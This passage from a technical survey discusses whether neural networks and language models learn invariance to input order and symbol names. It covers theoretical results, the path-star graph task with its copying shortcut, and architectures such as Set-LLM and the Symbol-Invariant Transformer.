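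If both hold, then

L(D, τ(w)) = L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w),

so the learner gives YY and YZ the same rating, and at least one of the ratings is wrong. The first condition holds here because neither Y nor Z occurs in the training words.

The second condition depends on how the network represents letters. A *one-hot encoding* gives each letter its own input, which is 1 when the letter is present and 0 otherwise. During training, the inputs for Y and Z are always 0. A weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so the training data never changes the weights attached to Y and Z. These weights stay at their random starting values, apart from any shrinking that the training method applies to all weights, so they contain nothing learned that distinguishes Y from Z.

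Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove this for networks that multiply their input by a weight matrix, are trained by ordinary gradient descent on a smooth loss, and start from random weights whose distribution the swap leaves unchanged. A particular network may still rate YY above YZ by chance, but the two ratings have the same distribution across random starts.

In experiments, networks were trained on 24 matching pairs, from AA to XX, and 48 pairs that did not match, and this was repeated 40 times. With one-hot letters, the ratings of the new pairs YY, ZZ, YZ and ZY showed no pattern, although these networks did not meet every condition of the theorem. When each letter was instead a random combination of three active inputs out of 26, the networks on average correctly rated the matching pairs YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY. With this encoding, new letters shared active inputs with familiar ones,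 so training had already adjusted some of the weights they used.

This result applies less directly to large language models. The ordinary version of the theorem assumes separate weights for the first and second letter. A transformer gives a token the same embedding wherever it appears, and its attention can compare two tokens directly. Pretrained BERT had attention patterns that linked copies of the same token, which is the comparison needed to judge YY. Language models have also seen nearly all their tokens many times in training. The theorem is better evidence that an invariance obvious to people may be absent from the data in the form the network receives.

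Training can instead produce an invariant solution if every token plays the same roles in the data. Musat and colleagues studied simplified transformers on tasks such as finding what followed "a" the last time it appeared. They proved that if relabelling the tokens leaves the distribution of training data unchanged, weights that start as combinations of a few basic operations, such as "look for the same token" or "look one place back", remain such combinations throughout training. These operations treat all tokens alike, so the network's method does not depend on the tokens' names. The proof covers only networks that start in this form. In experiments, the researchers saw ordinary networks move towards this form, but they did not prove this.

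### The cost of learning order from examples

*Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (Karim and Chlon, 2026) includes a controlled measurement of how much data it takes to learn an invariance. The input is a list of numbers, and the right answer is "yes" if the median is above 0, the standard deviation is above 0.8 and the range is above 2. None of these depends on the order of the list, so the task is exactly invariant to reordering. The table compares an unconstrained network with one that has the invariance built in.

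| Numbers in the list | Network | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Unconstrained | 85.8% | 94.2% | 96.8% |
| 8 | Invariant | 97.9% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| 16 | Unconstrained | 75.6% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| 16 | Invariant | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| 32 | Unconstrained | 70.8% | 75.7% | 81.0% |
| 32 | Invariant | 97.8% | 99.1% | 99.3% |

For every length of list, the unconstrained network did worse with 100,000 training examples than the invariant one did with 1,000, and the gap grew with the length of the list. Eight numbers can be ordered in about 40,000 ways, fewer than the 100,000 examples, but 32 numbers can be ordered in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ ways. The unconstrained network's predictions also changed when the researchers shuffled a list, though less so with more training. Karim and Chlon do not describe the two networks, which may have differed in other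 ways, so it is uncertain exactly how much of the gap comes from invariance.

More data helped in this experiment because the lists came in many different orders. In the main part of the paper, Karim and Chlon trained a network on only one form of robot arm command. A command can give the position each joint should reach or the change from its current position, and either form can be worked out from the other if the current position is known. The network was trained to predict the results of commands that gave positions. It then picked the right action out of 32 candidates 53.1% of the time when the commands gave positions, and 15.4% of the time when the same commands gave changes.

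Increasing the training set from 150 to 1,200 examples made the network's predictions much better for the form it had seen. But its predictions for the two forms agreed no more closely than before, because none of the added examples contained the second form. A language model is in a similar situation when its training text always states a kind of problem in one way. The robot data sets are small, so the exact numbers may not apply to language models.

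### When training finds the invariance

Networks sometimes replace a poor solution with an invariant one if training continues long enough. In *grokking*, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, begins to answer new ones correctly. Hwang and Park (2026) argue in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* that this change comes when the network learns the task's symmetries.

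One of Hwang and Park's tasks is addition modulo p, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by p. If p is 7, then 5 + 4 = 2. Swapping the two numbers doesn't change the answer, which is an invariance. They also use "symmetry" for relations between several answers. For example, if Ana is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cem, Ana must be older than Cem.

One study measured how far a network was from a symmetry by comparing the probabilities it gave to answers for questions that should have the same answer, such as 5 + 4 and 4 + 5. In 20 runs on each task, networks first memorised the training examples. Then the violations of symmetry decreased and accuracy on new examples rose. Finally, the networks' embeddings settled into a simple geometric shape, such as a circle for modular addition. The runs that reached perfect accuracy on new examples were exactly those in which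 the violations fell below a certain level.

This pattern is partly unavoidable. A network that answers both 5 + 4 and 4 + 5 correctly gives the same answer to both, so violations must be low by the time accuracy is perfect. Hwang and Park found stronger evidence by adding a penalty for violations to the training loss. The networks then generalised sooner, by a factor of up to 100 in one setting. But such a penalty can also give a network extra information. If 5 + 4 is in the training set and 4 + 5 is not, penalising different answers to the two gives the network the answer to 4 + 5. The experiment shows that learning the symmetry is enough to speed up generalisation, but it is weaker evidence about what happens in networks trained without the penalty.

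These tasks have few possible inputs, and the networks train on the same examples many times. For addition, an orbit under swapping has at most two members, so training can include a fairly large share of each orbit. There is little reason to expect the same from language models on problems with billions of versions.

How easily a network learns an invariance also depends on its design. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to classify three-dimensional shapes given as sets of points. They augmented the training data with a limited number of transformed copies of each shape. The networks needed only a few copies to learn to ignore shifts or changes of size, and somewhat more to learn to ignore rotations. Combinations of these were harder, and transformations that distort angles were the hardest. On one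 of the two data sets, the networks handled distorted shapes less well even after training on many copies.

Attention helps to explain why rotation is fairly easy. If xᵢ and xⱼ are the coordinates of two points as rows of numbers, the attention score between them is proportional to

xᵢ B xⱼᵀ,

where B is the product of two matrices of weights. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and rotating the whole shape changes neither. The network therefore needs only a simple setting of B to get scores that ignore rotation, and stretching the shape would still change them.

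These transformers had no position encodings or causal mask, so they ignored the order of the points from the start. The study therefore can't show how well a transformer learns to ignore order, but it suggests that networks learn an invariance more readily when their basic operations already fit it. In a language model, the causal mask and position encodings would tend to make order invariance one of the harder invariances to learn.

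### Invariance failures and spurious correlations

Much of this evidence is arguably about spurious correlations, which are a different problem from missing invariances. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) separates the two. A feature is informative if it correlates with the answer in the data. The answer is invariant to the feature if changing the feature alone would not change the answer. Eisenstein shows that a feature can be informative even when the answer is invariant to it, and uninformative even when the answer depends on it.

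The biased multiple-choice questions are an example of the first case. Position predicts the right option, but moving the option doesn't make it wrong. The LEGO chains are an example of the second. Changing a single plus to a minus always reverses the value of the last variable. But the generator chose every variable's value at random, so the last variable is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whichever sign a particular clause has. A method that judged each sign separately by its correlation with the answer would therefore discard the signs, even though the answer depends on them.

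The objection is therefore right that neither problem implies the other. A network can also lack an invariance when the data contain no lasting correlation to exploit. The order of the numbers in the lists doesn't affect the answer, yet the unconstrained network's predictions depended on it. The network may have fitted chance patterns, which any finite set of examples contains, or it may have had too few examples to learn that order doesn't matter. Balancing a data set, for instance by putting the right option in each position equally often, removes a reason to learn a position rule but doesn't make the network invariant. The flip rates reported earlier are consistent with this, since they remain well above zero even when the right answers are spread over the letters.

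In natural language, the two problems often occur together. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studies *syntactic templates*, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech. If most geography questions in a training set follow one template, a model can learn to associate that template with geography. The researchers trained OLMo-2 models on artificial data with such associations and found that the associations could override the meaning of a question. A model might answer "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to nonsense that mentions Paris and has the same grammatical pattern. The associations also lowered performance on questions whose template did not match their subject. Relying on the template does not hurt performance on the training data, where the correlation is real, but it causes an invariance failure when someone asks the same question in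 a different grammatical form.

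## What does a small graph-search task reveal about spurious solutions?

A network can learn a spurious solution even when the questions contain no misleading pattern, because training can reveal part of the answer. The clearest example is the *path-star task*, a small graph puzzle. People find it easy, but standard language models do no better than guessing.

### A puzzle with three arms

In a path-star graph, several arms lead away from one start node and never meet again. The input lists the graph's edges in random order and names the start node and a target, which is the last node of one arm. The model must write out that arm from start to target. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with three arms, whose edges could be listed like this:

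- Edges: 10–6, 4–9, 2–7, 5–10, 4–8, 1–3, 8–2, 4–5, 9–1
- Start: 4
- Target: 7
- Answer: 4, 8, 2, 7

In each edge, the node nearer the start comes first. The easiest method is to work backwards from 7. Only 2–7 ends in 7, only 8–2 ends in 2, and only 4–8 ends in 8, so the arm is 4, 8, 2, 7.

The task has two invariances. The nine edges can be listed in 9! = 362,880 orders, all with the same answer. The node labels are also arbitrary, but the answer contains them, so it is equivariant to relabeling. If 50 replaces 8 throughout, the answer becomes 4, 50, 2, 7. With 100 labels available, there are about 6.3 × 10¹⁹ ways to label the ten nodes. Changing the target to 6 creates a different problem, because the answer is then a different arm, 4, 5, 10, 6.

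### Copying from the supplied answer

In next-token training, the network sees the correct earlier tokens even if its own predictions of them were wrong. This practice is known as *teacher forcing*. In the example, it leads to these three predictions:

| Answer so far | Correct next node | Edges that begin with the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 4–8, 4–5, 4–9 |
| 4, 8 | 2 | 8–2 |
| 4, 8, 2 | 7 | 2–7 |

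Only the choice of 8 depends on the target. For each later node, the network can find the one edge that begins with the last supplied node and copy its other end. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced the task and named this rule the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

During training, a network that guesses the first node and copies the rest gets 78% of these three nodes right on average. After training, it no longer receives the correct first node, so it follows whichever arm it guessed and gets the whole arm right only a third of the time. With two arms of five nodes each, counting the start, the figures are 87.5% and 50%.

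Although the first node still contributes to the loss, Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that copying has by then removed the examples from which the network could have learned to search in stages. Without copying, the network would have to work one step back from the target to predict 2 and two steps back to predict 8. Once it copies, it is almost certain of every later node, so those nodes hardly change its weights any more.

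That leaves only the first node to learn from, and the network gets no credit for part of a solution. A network that can get from 7 back to 2, but not from 2 to 8, still has to guess. If there are ten candidate operations for each of four steps, only one of the 10⁴ = 10,000 combinations may work. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, learning from the first node alone takes time that grows exponentially with the number of steps. The proof makes their explanation plausible but doesn't establish that it describes a real network, because gradient descent doesn't try combinations one after another.

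### The experiments of 2024

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT-style transformer from scratch, a larger pretrained one (GPT-2 large), and Mamba, a recurrent network without attention. Each training set had 200,000 examples with labels drawn from 100 values. The test graphs had the same number and length of arms as the training graphs, so the networks did not have to generalise to larger graphs.

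All the networks fitted their training data, but on new graphs their accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms. They chose the first node no better than chance. When given a random neighbour of the start node, the networks followed that arm to its end almost 100% of the time, except on some graphs with many arms. This is good evidence that they had learned to copy.

Two changes to the training supported the explanation. When the networks had to write the arm backwards, from target to start, even those trained from scratch learned the task, because each node was then easy to find from the one before. The second change replaced all the supplied answer nodes with an uninformative token, so that there was nothing to copy. In most cases, the networks could then no longer fit even the training data, but on some of the easier graphs they learned the task and generalised to new examples.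 With GPT-2 large, accuracy rose first on the later nodes, as expected if the network was working back from the target.

Bachmann and Nagarajan concluded that next-token training can fail to produce an accurate next-token predictor. This differs from the familiar objection that small errors add up as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has a more than 85% chance of containing an error. Checking and correcting the output can help with such errors, but can't recover a plan the model never learned. They also conjectured, without testing it, that the failure extends to tasks such as story-writing, where an author may need to decide on a backstory before writing the conflict that appears earlier in the text. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls the path-star task a "minimal textbook adversarial example" for next-token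 learning.

### Is copying the cause?

Frydenlund first reproduced the failure, using two million training examples and 11 runs for each number of arms from two to five, and no run succeeded. Frydenlund then trained the network to predict only the first node, which left nothing to copy, and again every run failed. Copying therefore can't be interfering directly with the choice of arm. Bachmann and Nagarajan clarified that they blame the loss of the training signal from the later nodes, and this version lacks that signal too. The experiment is compatible with their account, but it leaves open why the network learns so little from the first node alone.

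Frydenlund next kept each arm's edges together and in order, and shuffled only the arms. When the question came before the graph, every run succeeded. But in this format the correct first node is always a fixed number of tokens before the target, so a network can find it by counting back. That rule would fail if all the edges were shuffled, so these networks may have only replaced one spurious solution with another.

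Frydenlund tried to stop networks trained on graphs with fully shuffled edges from relying on accidental patterns in the labels. For two arms of five nodes, there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to label the nodes and choose a target, so a training set almost never contains the same graph with two different targets. A network can then associate the answer with any labels that happen to appear with it. Frydenlund added copies of each graph with a different target and answer, which showed the network that the answer depends on the target.

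The extra copies helped most in a transformer without a causal mask that learned to fill in hidden answer nodes. The larger version of this network succeeded in 91–100% of runs with the copies and 18–100% without them. An encoder-decoder, which reads the graph without a causal mask and then writes its answer from left to right, succeeded in at most five of 11 runs. This result was still important because the network had learned by teacher forcing. The standard decoder-only design, with a causal mask throughout, never succeeded. Frydenlund concluded that the problem was teacher forcing combined with a causal model, not teacher forcing alone.

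### Changes that let standard models learn

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, went further and taught the task to small decoder-only networks, with eight or nine layers, using 100 million newly generated examples. The question came before the graph, and there were only as many labels as nodes. This setup alone was not enough for them to learn the task, as the first row of the table shows. A run counted as successful if the network got more than 95% of the arms completely right. The percentages are averages over graphs with two to five arms, with five runs for each.

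| Change to the training | Arms of 5 nodes | Arms of 7 nodes | Does it prevent copying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | No |
| List each arm's edges in order, interleaved with those of other arms | 90% | 40% | No |
| Hide stretches of the supplied answer | 90% | 45% | Partly |
| Rank all the upcoming nodes as well as predicting the next one | 95% | 85% | No |
| Add side branches to the correct arm | 100% | 60% | Partly |
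| Name any node on the arm as the target | 80% | 60% | No |
| Vary the length of the arms (up to the length shown) | 100% | 20% | No |

Letting any node be the target shows most clearly how such a change can help. If the target is 8, it is also the first node. If the target is 2, the network has to take one step back from it, and if the target is 7, two steps. The network can learn part of the method for the harder questions from the easier ones. The later nodes are still as easy to copy as before, and the target in the test questions is still the end of an arm.

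Frydenlund's explanation, "supervision adulteration," is that the original task supplies too much of the answer, which leaves the network without easier subproblems. Frydenlund argues that most of the successful changes work by restoring these subproblems. For instance, if the network can't see 8 when it has to predict 2, it must work back one step from 7.

Another experiment suggests that the networks struggle to follow an arm, rather than to choose between arms. Before answering, they had to list the first and last node of every arm as pairs, sorted by label. Only four of 80 runs learned the task. When the list was sorted by first node, for example, the networks wrote the correct first nodes but guessed which end node belonged to each. Following an arm from one end to the other involves no choice, so these networks had failed to connect the shuffled edges. This result weakens the case for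 calling the task a test of planning.

When the networks wrote the correct arm backwards before giving it forwards, every run succeeded. But networks that could list the arm's nodes in any order before answering did not discover that the backward order makes the task easy, and had to learn it from examples.

None of the changes worked reliably on larger graphs. Results also depended on details of the set-up. Naming any node as the target succeeded in 16 of 20 runs on arms of five nodes, but in only 3 of 20 when Frydenlund returned to a fixed training set, 100 labels and a question placed after the graph. Such a low success rate could explain why an earlier study reported that the same change did not work.

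### What the failure has to do with invariance

The copying rule has both of the task's invariances, to edge order and to node names. Shuffling the edges doesn't change the fact that the edge beginning with 8 ends in 2, and renaming the nodes changes the copied label to match. But the rule ignores the target, which does change the answer. It is therefore too insensitive, like the spanning-tree networks of Dong and Qin, which learned to disregard edits that mattered. A trained network might also choose different arms for different edge orders, because it has no good basis for choosing among them. Its high flip rate would then be a result of its failure to search, not the cause.

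Missing invariance to labels explains part of the original result. The networks predicted the first node correctly on all 200,000 training graphs but did no better than chance on new ones, so they must have memorised the answers or used accidental patterns in the labels. But the failure remains when the training data leave little room for either. With two arms of five nodes and only nine labels, there are 362,880 distinct combinations of graph and target. In Frydenlund's 100 million examples, each would appear about 275 times on average, mostly with different edge orders. The networks still chose the first node at chance, even in training, which a lack of examples with other labels can't explain.

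*Lost in Serialization* (2025) describes a graph task where a model's lack of label invariance matters more directly. The task is to match nodes from two groups, and in the original data each group is always numbered consecutively, such as 1 to x and x + 1 to n. A model can learn to rely on this pattern during fine-tuning, and its performance then drops when the nodes are relabeled. The path-star task has no such pattern because its labels are random.

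Edge order is a more likely cause. In the 2024 paper, Frydenlund calls the shuffling of individual edges a "culprit", because it hides which edges belong to the same arm. The 2025 paper adds that a decoder-only network needs two rules for joining a pair of edges, one for each order in which they can appear. The causal mask lets information pass only from an earlier edge to a later one, so it passes from 8–2 to 2–7 if 8–2 comes first in the list, and from 2–7 to 8–2 if 2–7 does.

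The interleaved lists test this fairly directly. They keep the labels, targets and loss the same but put the edges of each arm in order, and success on arms of five nodes rises from 0% to 90%. For two such arms, this cuts the number of possible edge orders from 40,320 to 70, so the network has far fewer orders to treat alike. But it also needs only one rule for joining edges, so, as with shuffled premises, the experiment can't separate a failure to learn invariance from the extra work that some orders require.

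The causal mask is not the only obstacle. The encoder-decoder could read the graph in both directions, but it failed in every run on fully shuffled edges until Frydenlund added the copies with different targets. It still used position encodings, so its architecture did not make it invariant to edge order. Frydenlund mentions "permutation invariance", but in a note about the order in which a model generates the nodes of its answer, not the order of the input edges.

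### Weighing the explanations

Limited expressive power can't explain the failure on short arms. Frydenlund proved that a decoder-only transformer can represent a solution, and when the training examples changed, networks of the same size as those that failed did learn a solution. Limited expressive power is harder to rule out for long arms, because a method that follows one edge per layer needs more layers as the arms grow. Faster methods exist, but they may be harder to learn.

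The training objective partly explains the failure. Frydenlund's baseline confirms that next-token training can fail on a task the network is able to represent. But two of the successful changes, naming any node and varying the length of the arms, used ordinary next-token training with fully supplied answers. So the broader suspicion that this kind of training cannot teach a network to look ahead is unfounded, at least for small graphs.

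Other objectives do have an advantage over next-token training. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026), next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy on graphs with two arms, while networks trained to predict several tokens at once succeeded. Next-token training began to work on binary trees designed to prevent copying. This result is consistent with both accounts, because changing the graph may have created easier subproblems as well as preventing copying. Predicting several tokens is not always enough. On graphs with five arms of length five, *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports perfect accuracy only for networks that also learned to predict the order of upcoming tokens, an objective similar to Frydenlund's ranking.

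The evidence against copying as the whole cause is stronger. Networks failed even when there was nothing to copy, and in other cases they succeeded although copying was as easy as before. A shortage of easier subproblems fits both results better. But Frydenlund's claim that such subproblems are *necessary* is too strong, because networks still succeeded in 90% of runs on arms of five nodes with interleaved lists, which added no easier subproblems. Frydenlund also acknowledges that these subproblems are hard to define formally and that nobody has explained why the network needs them.

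To test the role of invariance separately, one would need to train a network that ignores edge order by design on the original task. If it learned to search, the need to treat many edge orders alike would be a major cause of the original failure. If it still failed, the shortage of subproblems would be the better explanation. One could also train a network on interleaved lists and measure how often its answers change when the edges are fully shuffled. Frydenlund's success rates measure how accurate each training method is, not how consistent a network's answers are across an orbit.

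These experiments provide little evidence of how often large language models make the same mistake. Frydenlund expects the problem mainly in tasks where a model must reconstruct a graph from shuffled edges, and doubts that it is common elsewhere. Models that write out their reasoning can also avoid having to choose the first node immediately. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), which uses graphs with ten arms of length ten, notes that transformers struggle to output the correct path directly but can search the graph effectively if they write out intermediate steps.

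## Can order and naming invariance be built into the network?

A designer can build a transformer that provably ignores the order of a list or the choice of names, as long as the input marks which parts are interchangeable. An ordinary language model could get the same guarantee by sorting. If it first put every list of options into alphabetical order, its later layers would receive the same input for all 24 versions of the France question and give the same answer.

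### Undoing a shuffle

Alur and colleagues asked whether a decoder-only transformer, which has a causal mask throughout, can put a shuffled list back in order within its layers. Their task is easier than real sorting because the items are already separated from one another and the input includes a description of the shuffle, so the network doesn't have to work out the right order. If the rows of a matrix Y are the items in their original order, and P is the matrix of zeros and ones that describes the shuffle, the network receives P and PY and has to produce Y. Multiplying PY on the left by Pᵀ would be enough, because PᵀPY = Y.

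Suppose the original order is Budapest, Paris, Zurich, and the shuffled order is Zurich, Budapest, Paris. The input then has six rows, and the first three give the original places of the items:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 3 | 1 | 2 | Zurich | Budapest | Paris |

Each layer computes new numbers for every row, and the restored list has to appear in order somewhere in these rows. Budapest comes first and needs two rows after it, so the last row it can occupy is row 4. But Budapest enters the network in row 5, and the causal mask prevents row 4 from using anything in row 5.

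Every shuffle that changes the order causes this problem, because at least one item has to move to an earlier place. Extra layers don't help because they all have the same mask, so the theorem holds for any depth and any weights. Alur and colleagues add that the task remains impossible if the items come before the description. In the example, row 4 could then use all three cities, but only the "3" from the description. The "3" puts Zurich in third place but doesn't determine which of the other two cities comes first.

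They also prove that either of two changes makes the task possible. One is to remove the causal mask, after which two layers are enough. In the first layer, each item copies its entry from the description, so Budapest gets the label 1. In the second, the first place in the answer collects the item labelled 1, the second place collects the item labelled 2, and so on. The other change keeps the mask but adds blank "scratch tokens" after the list, one for each item, which can carry out the second step because they come after all the items.

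The scratch tokens can contain anything. Alur and colleagues therefore conjecture that writing out intermediate steps may help language models partly by giving them extra tokens to compute with, even if the text itself is useless. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

The researchers also trained a small network on lists of ten items, each a string of ten random zeros and ones. Its squared error was about 2.5 with the mask and 0.00015 without it. Answering 0.5 for every digit would also give an error of 2.5 per item, because each of the ten digits contributes 0.25.

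The theorem requires the masked network to fail only on items that have to move to an earlier place, because the mask blocks only those. The network did worse than this, possibly because of where the answer had to appear. In the proof for networks without a mask, the restored list appears in the rows of the description, which come before all the items. If the experiment used the same rows, the masked network had no access to any item and was certain to fail.

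### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers a simplified transformer that has only attention layers, without the steps that process each token separately. More importantly, it applies only when the network has to produce the whole restored list in one pass, without any extra tokens.

Most questions about a list can be answered without sorting it. Even with a causal mask, the last token can attend to every item. If it gives all the items equal weight and ignores their positions, it gets their average, which is the same in every order. A network could add up a column of numbers this way, and choosing Paris from four cities doesn't require sorting either.

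A model that writes its answer one token at a time also avoids the restriction, because each token it writes comes after all the items, just as a scratch token does. The theorem therefore rules out only one way for standard models to achieve invariance. It can't explain why a model changes its answer to a multiple-choice question when the options are reordered, since a decoder-only network can represent a rule that ignores their order.

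### Giving options the same position

A designer can keep the order out of the calculation instead of undoing it. *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues, 2024) does this with Set-Based Prompting, which works on existing models without further training. Egressy and Stühmer's Set-LLM changes more of the network and needs training.

Both methods start by numbering every option from the same position. Suppose the options in the France question start at position 6, and that Budapest and Heidelberg take two tokens each:

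| Token | Normal position | Set-Based Prompting | Set-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buda | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| pest | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Paris | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Heidel | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| berg | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Zurich | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| First token after the options | 12 | 8 | 12 |

The positions still show that "pest" follows "Buda", but not that Paris follows Budapest.

The second step is to change the mask so that tokens in one option can't attend to tokens in another. Text after the options can still attend to all of them. Set-Based Prompting otherwise keeps the causal mask. Set-LLM applies the causal mask only to the model's response, so tokens in the question can also attend to the options.

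Egressy and Stühmer show why shared positions are not enough in a network without a causal mask. If the facts are "Paris is great" and "London is awful", swapping "great" and "awful" leaves the same words at the same positions, so the network can't tell which city is great. Preventing the two facts from attending to each other solves this, because "great" can then attend to "Paris" but not to "London".

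The proof of invariance relies on the fact that a sum, such as the weighted sum in attention, doesn't depend on the order of its terms. When Paris and Zurich swap places, their position numbers stay the same, and so does the set of tokens that each token can attend to, so every sum has the same terms as before.

In matrix form, let X hold the numbers for all the tokens, A the attention shares, W the weights that produce the values, and P the reordering. After the reordering, the input is PX and the shares are PAPᵀ, so the layer produces

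(PAPᵀ)(PX)W = P(AXW),

because PᵀP = I. The options' numbers move with the options, and nothing else changes. This is true of every layer, and the last token of the prompt is not part of an option, so the model's output is exactly the same.

On a computer, adding numbers in a different order can change the rounding, and small differences can build up over many layers. Egressy and Stühmer trained their models with 16-bit numbers but tested them with 32-bit ones, and saw no inconsistencies.

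The guarantee also requires options without letters or numbers, because these would reveal the order. The model must therefore answer with the text of the option it chooses, which avoids symbol binding rather than improving it. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues put the numbers back, accuracy rose for every ordering, but the guarantee no longer held.

### Accuracy in random and worst-case order

Set-Based Prompting gives a trained model inputs unlike those it was trained on, so some loss of accuracy is expected. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on CommonsenseQA with the options in normal order, in reversed order, and with Set-Based Prompting. For every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct, accuracy with Set-Based Prompting was between the share of questions the model got right in both orders and the share it got right in at least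 one.

They also ran some of the models on MMLU with the four answer options in all 24 orders. Set-Based Prompting did at least as well as a typical order for the Llama 2 models, but only as well as the worst order for Llama 3. Using it with Llama 3 would therefore give consistent answers but lower accuracy than almost any fixed order.

Set-LLM avoids this loss by training the modified network. Egressy and Stühmer first trained each model on about 10,000 instruction-following examples, then on the multiple-choice test in question. The table compares an ordinary Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, with its Set-LLM version after both received the same training.

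| Test | Options | Ordinary model, average over orders | Ordinary model, worst case (right in every order) | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 2 | 84.0% | 77.3% | 85.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 | 56.3% | 26.9% | 65.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 77.9% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| SIQA (social situations) | 3 | 74.3% | 64.0% | 76.2% |

Across five models and these four tests, Set-LLM beat the ordinary version's average accuracy in 18 of 20 comparisons and its worst-case accuracy in all 20. In 16 of the 20, it also beat a vote over the ordinary model's answers with the options in different orders, which takes 24 runs for a four-option question.

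Invariance probably doesn't account for all of the large gain on ARC-Challenge. A version of Gemma 2B without the causal mask in the prompt, but with ordinary positions, scored 61.3% on average after the same training. It achieved more than half of the improvement even though it was far from invariant, with a worst-case accuracy of 34.5%. The gain also depended on the instruction examples, without which Set-LLM scored 57.8%, only 2.6 points above the ordinary model. This may be because ARC-Challenge has just 1,119 training questions from which to learn a new way of reading the prompt.

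Even with the instruction examples, Set-LLM still answered 35% of the ARC-Challenge questions wrongly in every order.

### When options depend on one another

Processing the options separately also removes information. McIlroy-Young and colleagues point out that a model can normally use the first option when it processes the second, which lets it represent the second more precisely. With their method, the model can compare the options only when it processes the text after them.

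This matters most when options refer to one another. "Both a) and b)" is meaningless without letters. "All of the above" keeps its meaning, but the network has to process it without the statements it refers to. The simplest solution is to leave "all of the above" out of the set and put it afterwards as ordinary text, where the network can use the other options to process it.

Building in order invariance could hurt performance more on premises, because a model has to combine them. With Set-Based Prompting, the model can combine the rules "if the pump is on, the valve opens" and "if the valve opens, the tank fills" only in later tokens. Set-LLM's mask also lets information pass between the rules indirectly, because the question's tokens can attend to both rules in one layer and each rule can attend to the question in the next.

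Neither study tests reasoning from several premises. In the closest experiment, McIlroy-Young and colleagues hid the answer to a question in one of ten documents. Accuracy was highest when they divided the documents into a few groups, which removed only part of the order information, rather than treating all ten as a set. This suggests that, without retraining, a model becomes less accurate as its input moves further from a normal prompt.

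Egressy and Stühmer tested Set-LLM only on multiple-choice questions, but they suggest treating a graph as a set of edges, which would allow the missing path-star experiment.

### One copy of the input for each name

Names need a different solution, because a network has to know when two names are the same. Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, solve this by giving the network one copy of the input, or "stream", for each variable. Each stream marks its own variable as "this" and all the others as "other". The formula "(a or not b) and c" has three streams:

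| Stream | Formula |
|---|---|
| a | (this or not other) and other |
| b | (other or not this) and other |
| c | (other or not other) and this |

No stream contains names, and the same weights process every stream. But a single stream loses too much information. In the stream for c, a and b become the same word, so the first part of the formula looks as if it must always be true. The network therefore also builds a combined version of the formula, which takes the numbers from stream a where a occurs and from stream b where b occurs. For words such as "or", it averages the numbers from all the streams. Every stream can then attend to the combined version.

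To produce an answer, the network takes the score for each variable from that variable's stream. Renaming the variables only changes which stream belongs to which name, and neither the shared weights nor the averages depend on that. If f is the renaming and M the network, then

M(f(x)) = f(M(x)).

Işık and Li call their design the Symbol-Invariant Transformer, but it is equivariant rather than invariant, because the names in the answer change with those in the question.

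Researchers trained networks with fewer than three million weights to find values that make a formula true. For "a or b", setting a to true is enough. In one experiment, they renamed the variables in the training data so that the names always appeared in the same order in the answers. An ordinary transformer trained on this data solved only 41.6% of the normal test formulas, compared with 95.6% after training on the original data. The Symbol-Invariant Transformer solved 98.0%. An ordinary transformer whose training also included renaming solved 93.9%, so most of the drop was avoidable without a new design.

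The design also works with more names than appeared in training. After training on formulas with at most five variables, it solved 95.1% of a test set with longer formulas and up to ten variables. When Işık and Li removed the attention to the combined version, it solved 72.4%.

Their comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 shows that a model can be accurate without being equivariant. GPT-5.2 solved 99.7% of the ordinary test formulas. But when formulas had five variables, almost every renaming changed its answer, even after the researchers translated the names back. This is partly because many formulas have several solutions, so two different answers can both be right. The researchers also let GPT-5.2 reason when they measured accuracy, but not when they measured consistency.

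On a second task, about statements such as "a stays true until b does", the Symbol-Invariant Transformer solved 90.5% of the harder test set and GPT-5.2 solved 81.5%. Equivariance can't explain much of this result, since ordinary small transformers trained on the task did about as well. Işık and Li think the main difficulty in this task is reasoning about time, not keeping the variables apart.

The amount of computation grows with the number of names. Ten variables caused no difficulty, but the researchers expect the computation to become impractical for programs with hundreds. The network also can't introduce a name that is absent from the input, because that name would have no stream. It therefore can't write most programs or many proofs.

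### Digits and colours in puzzles

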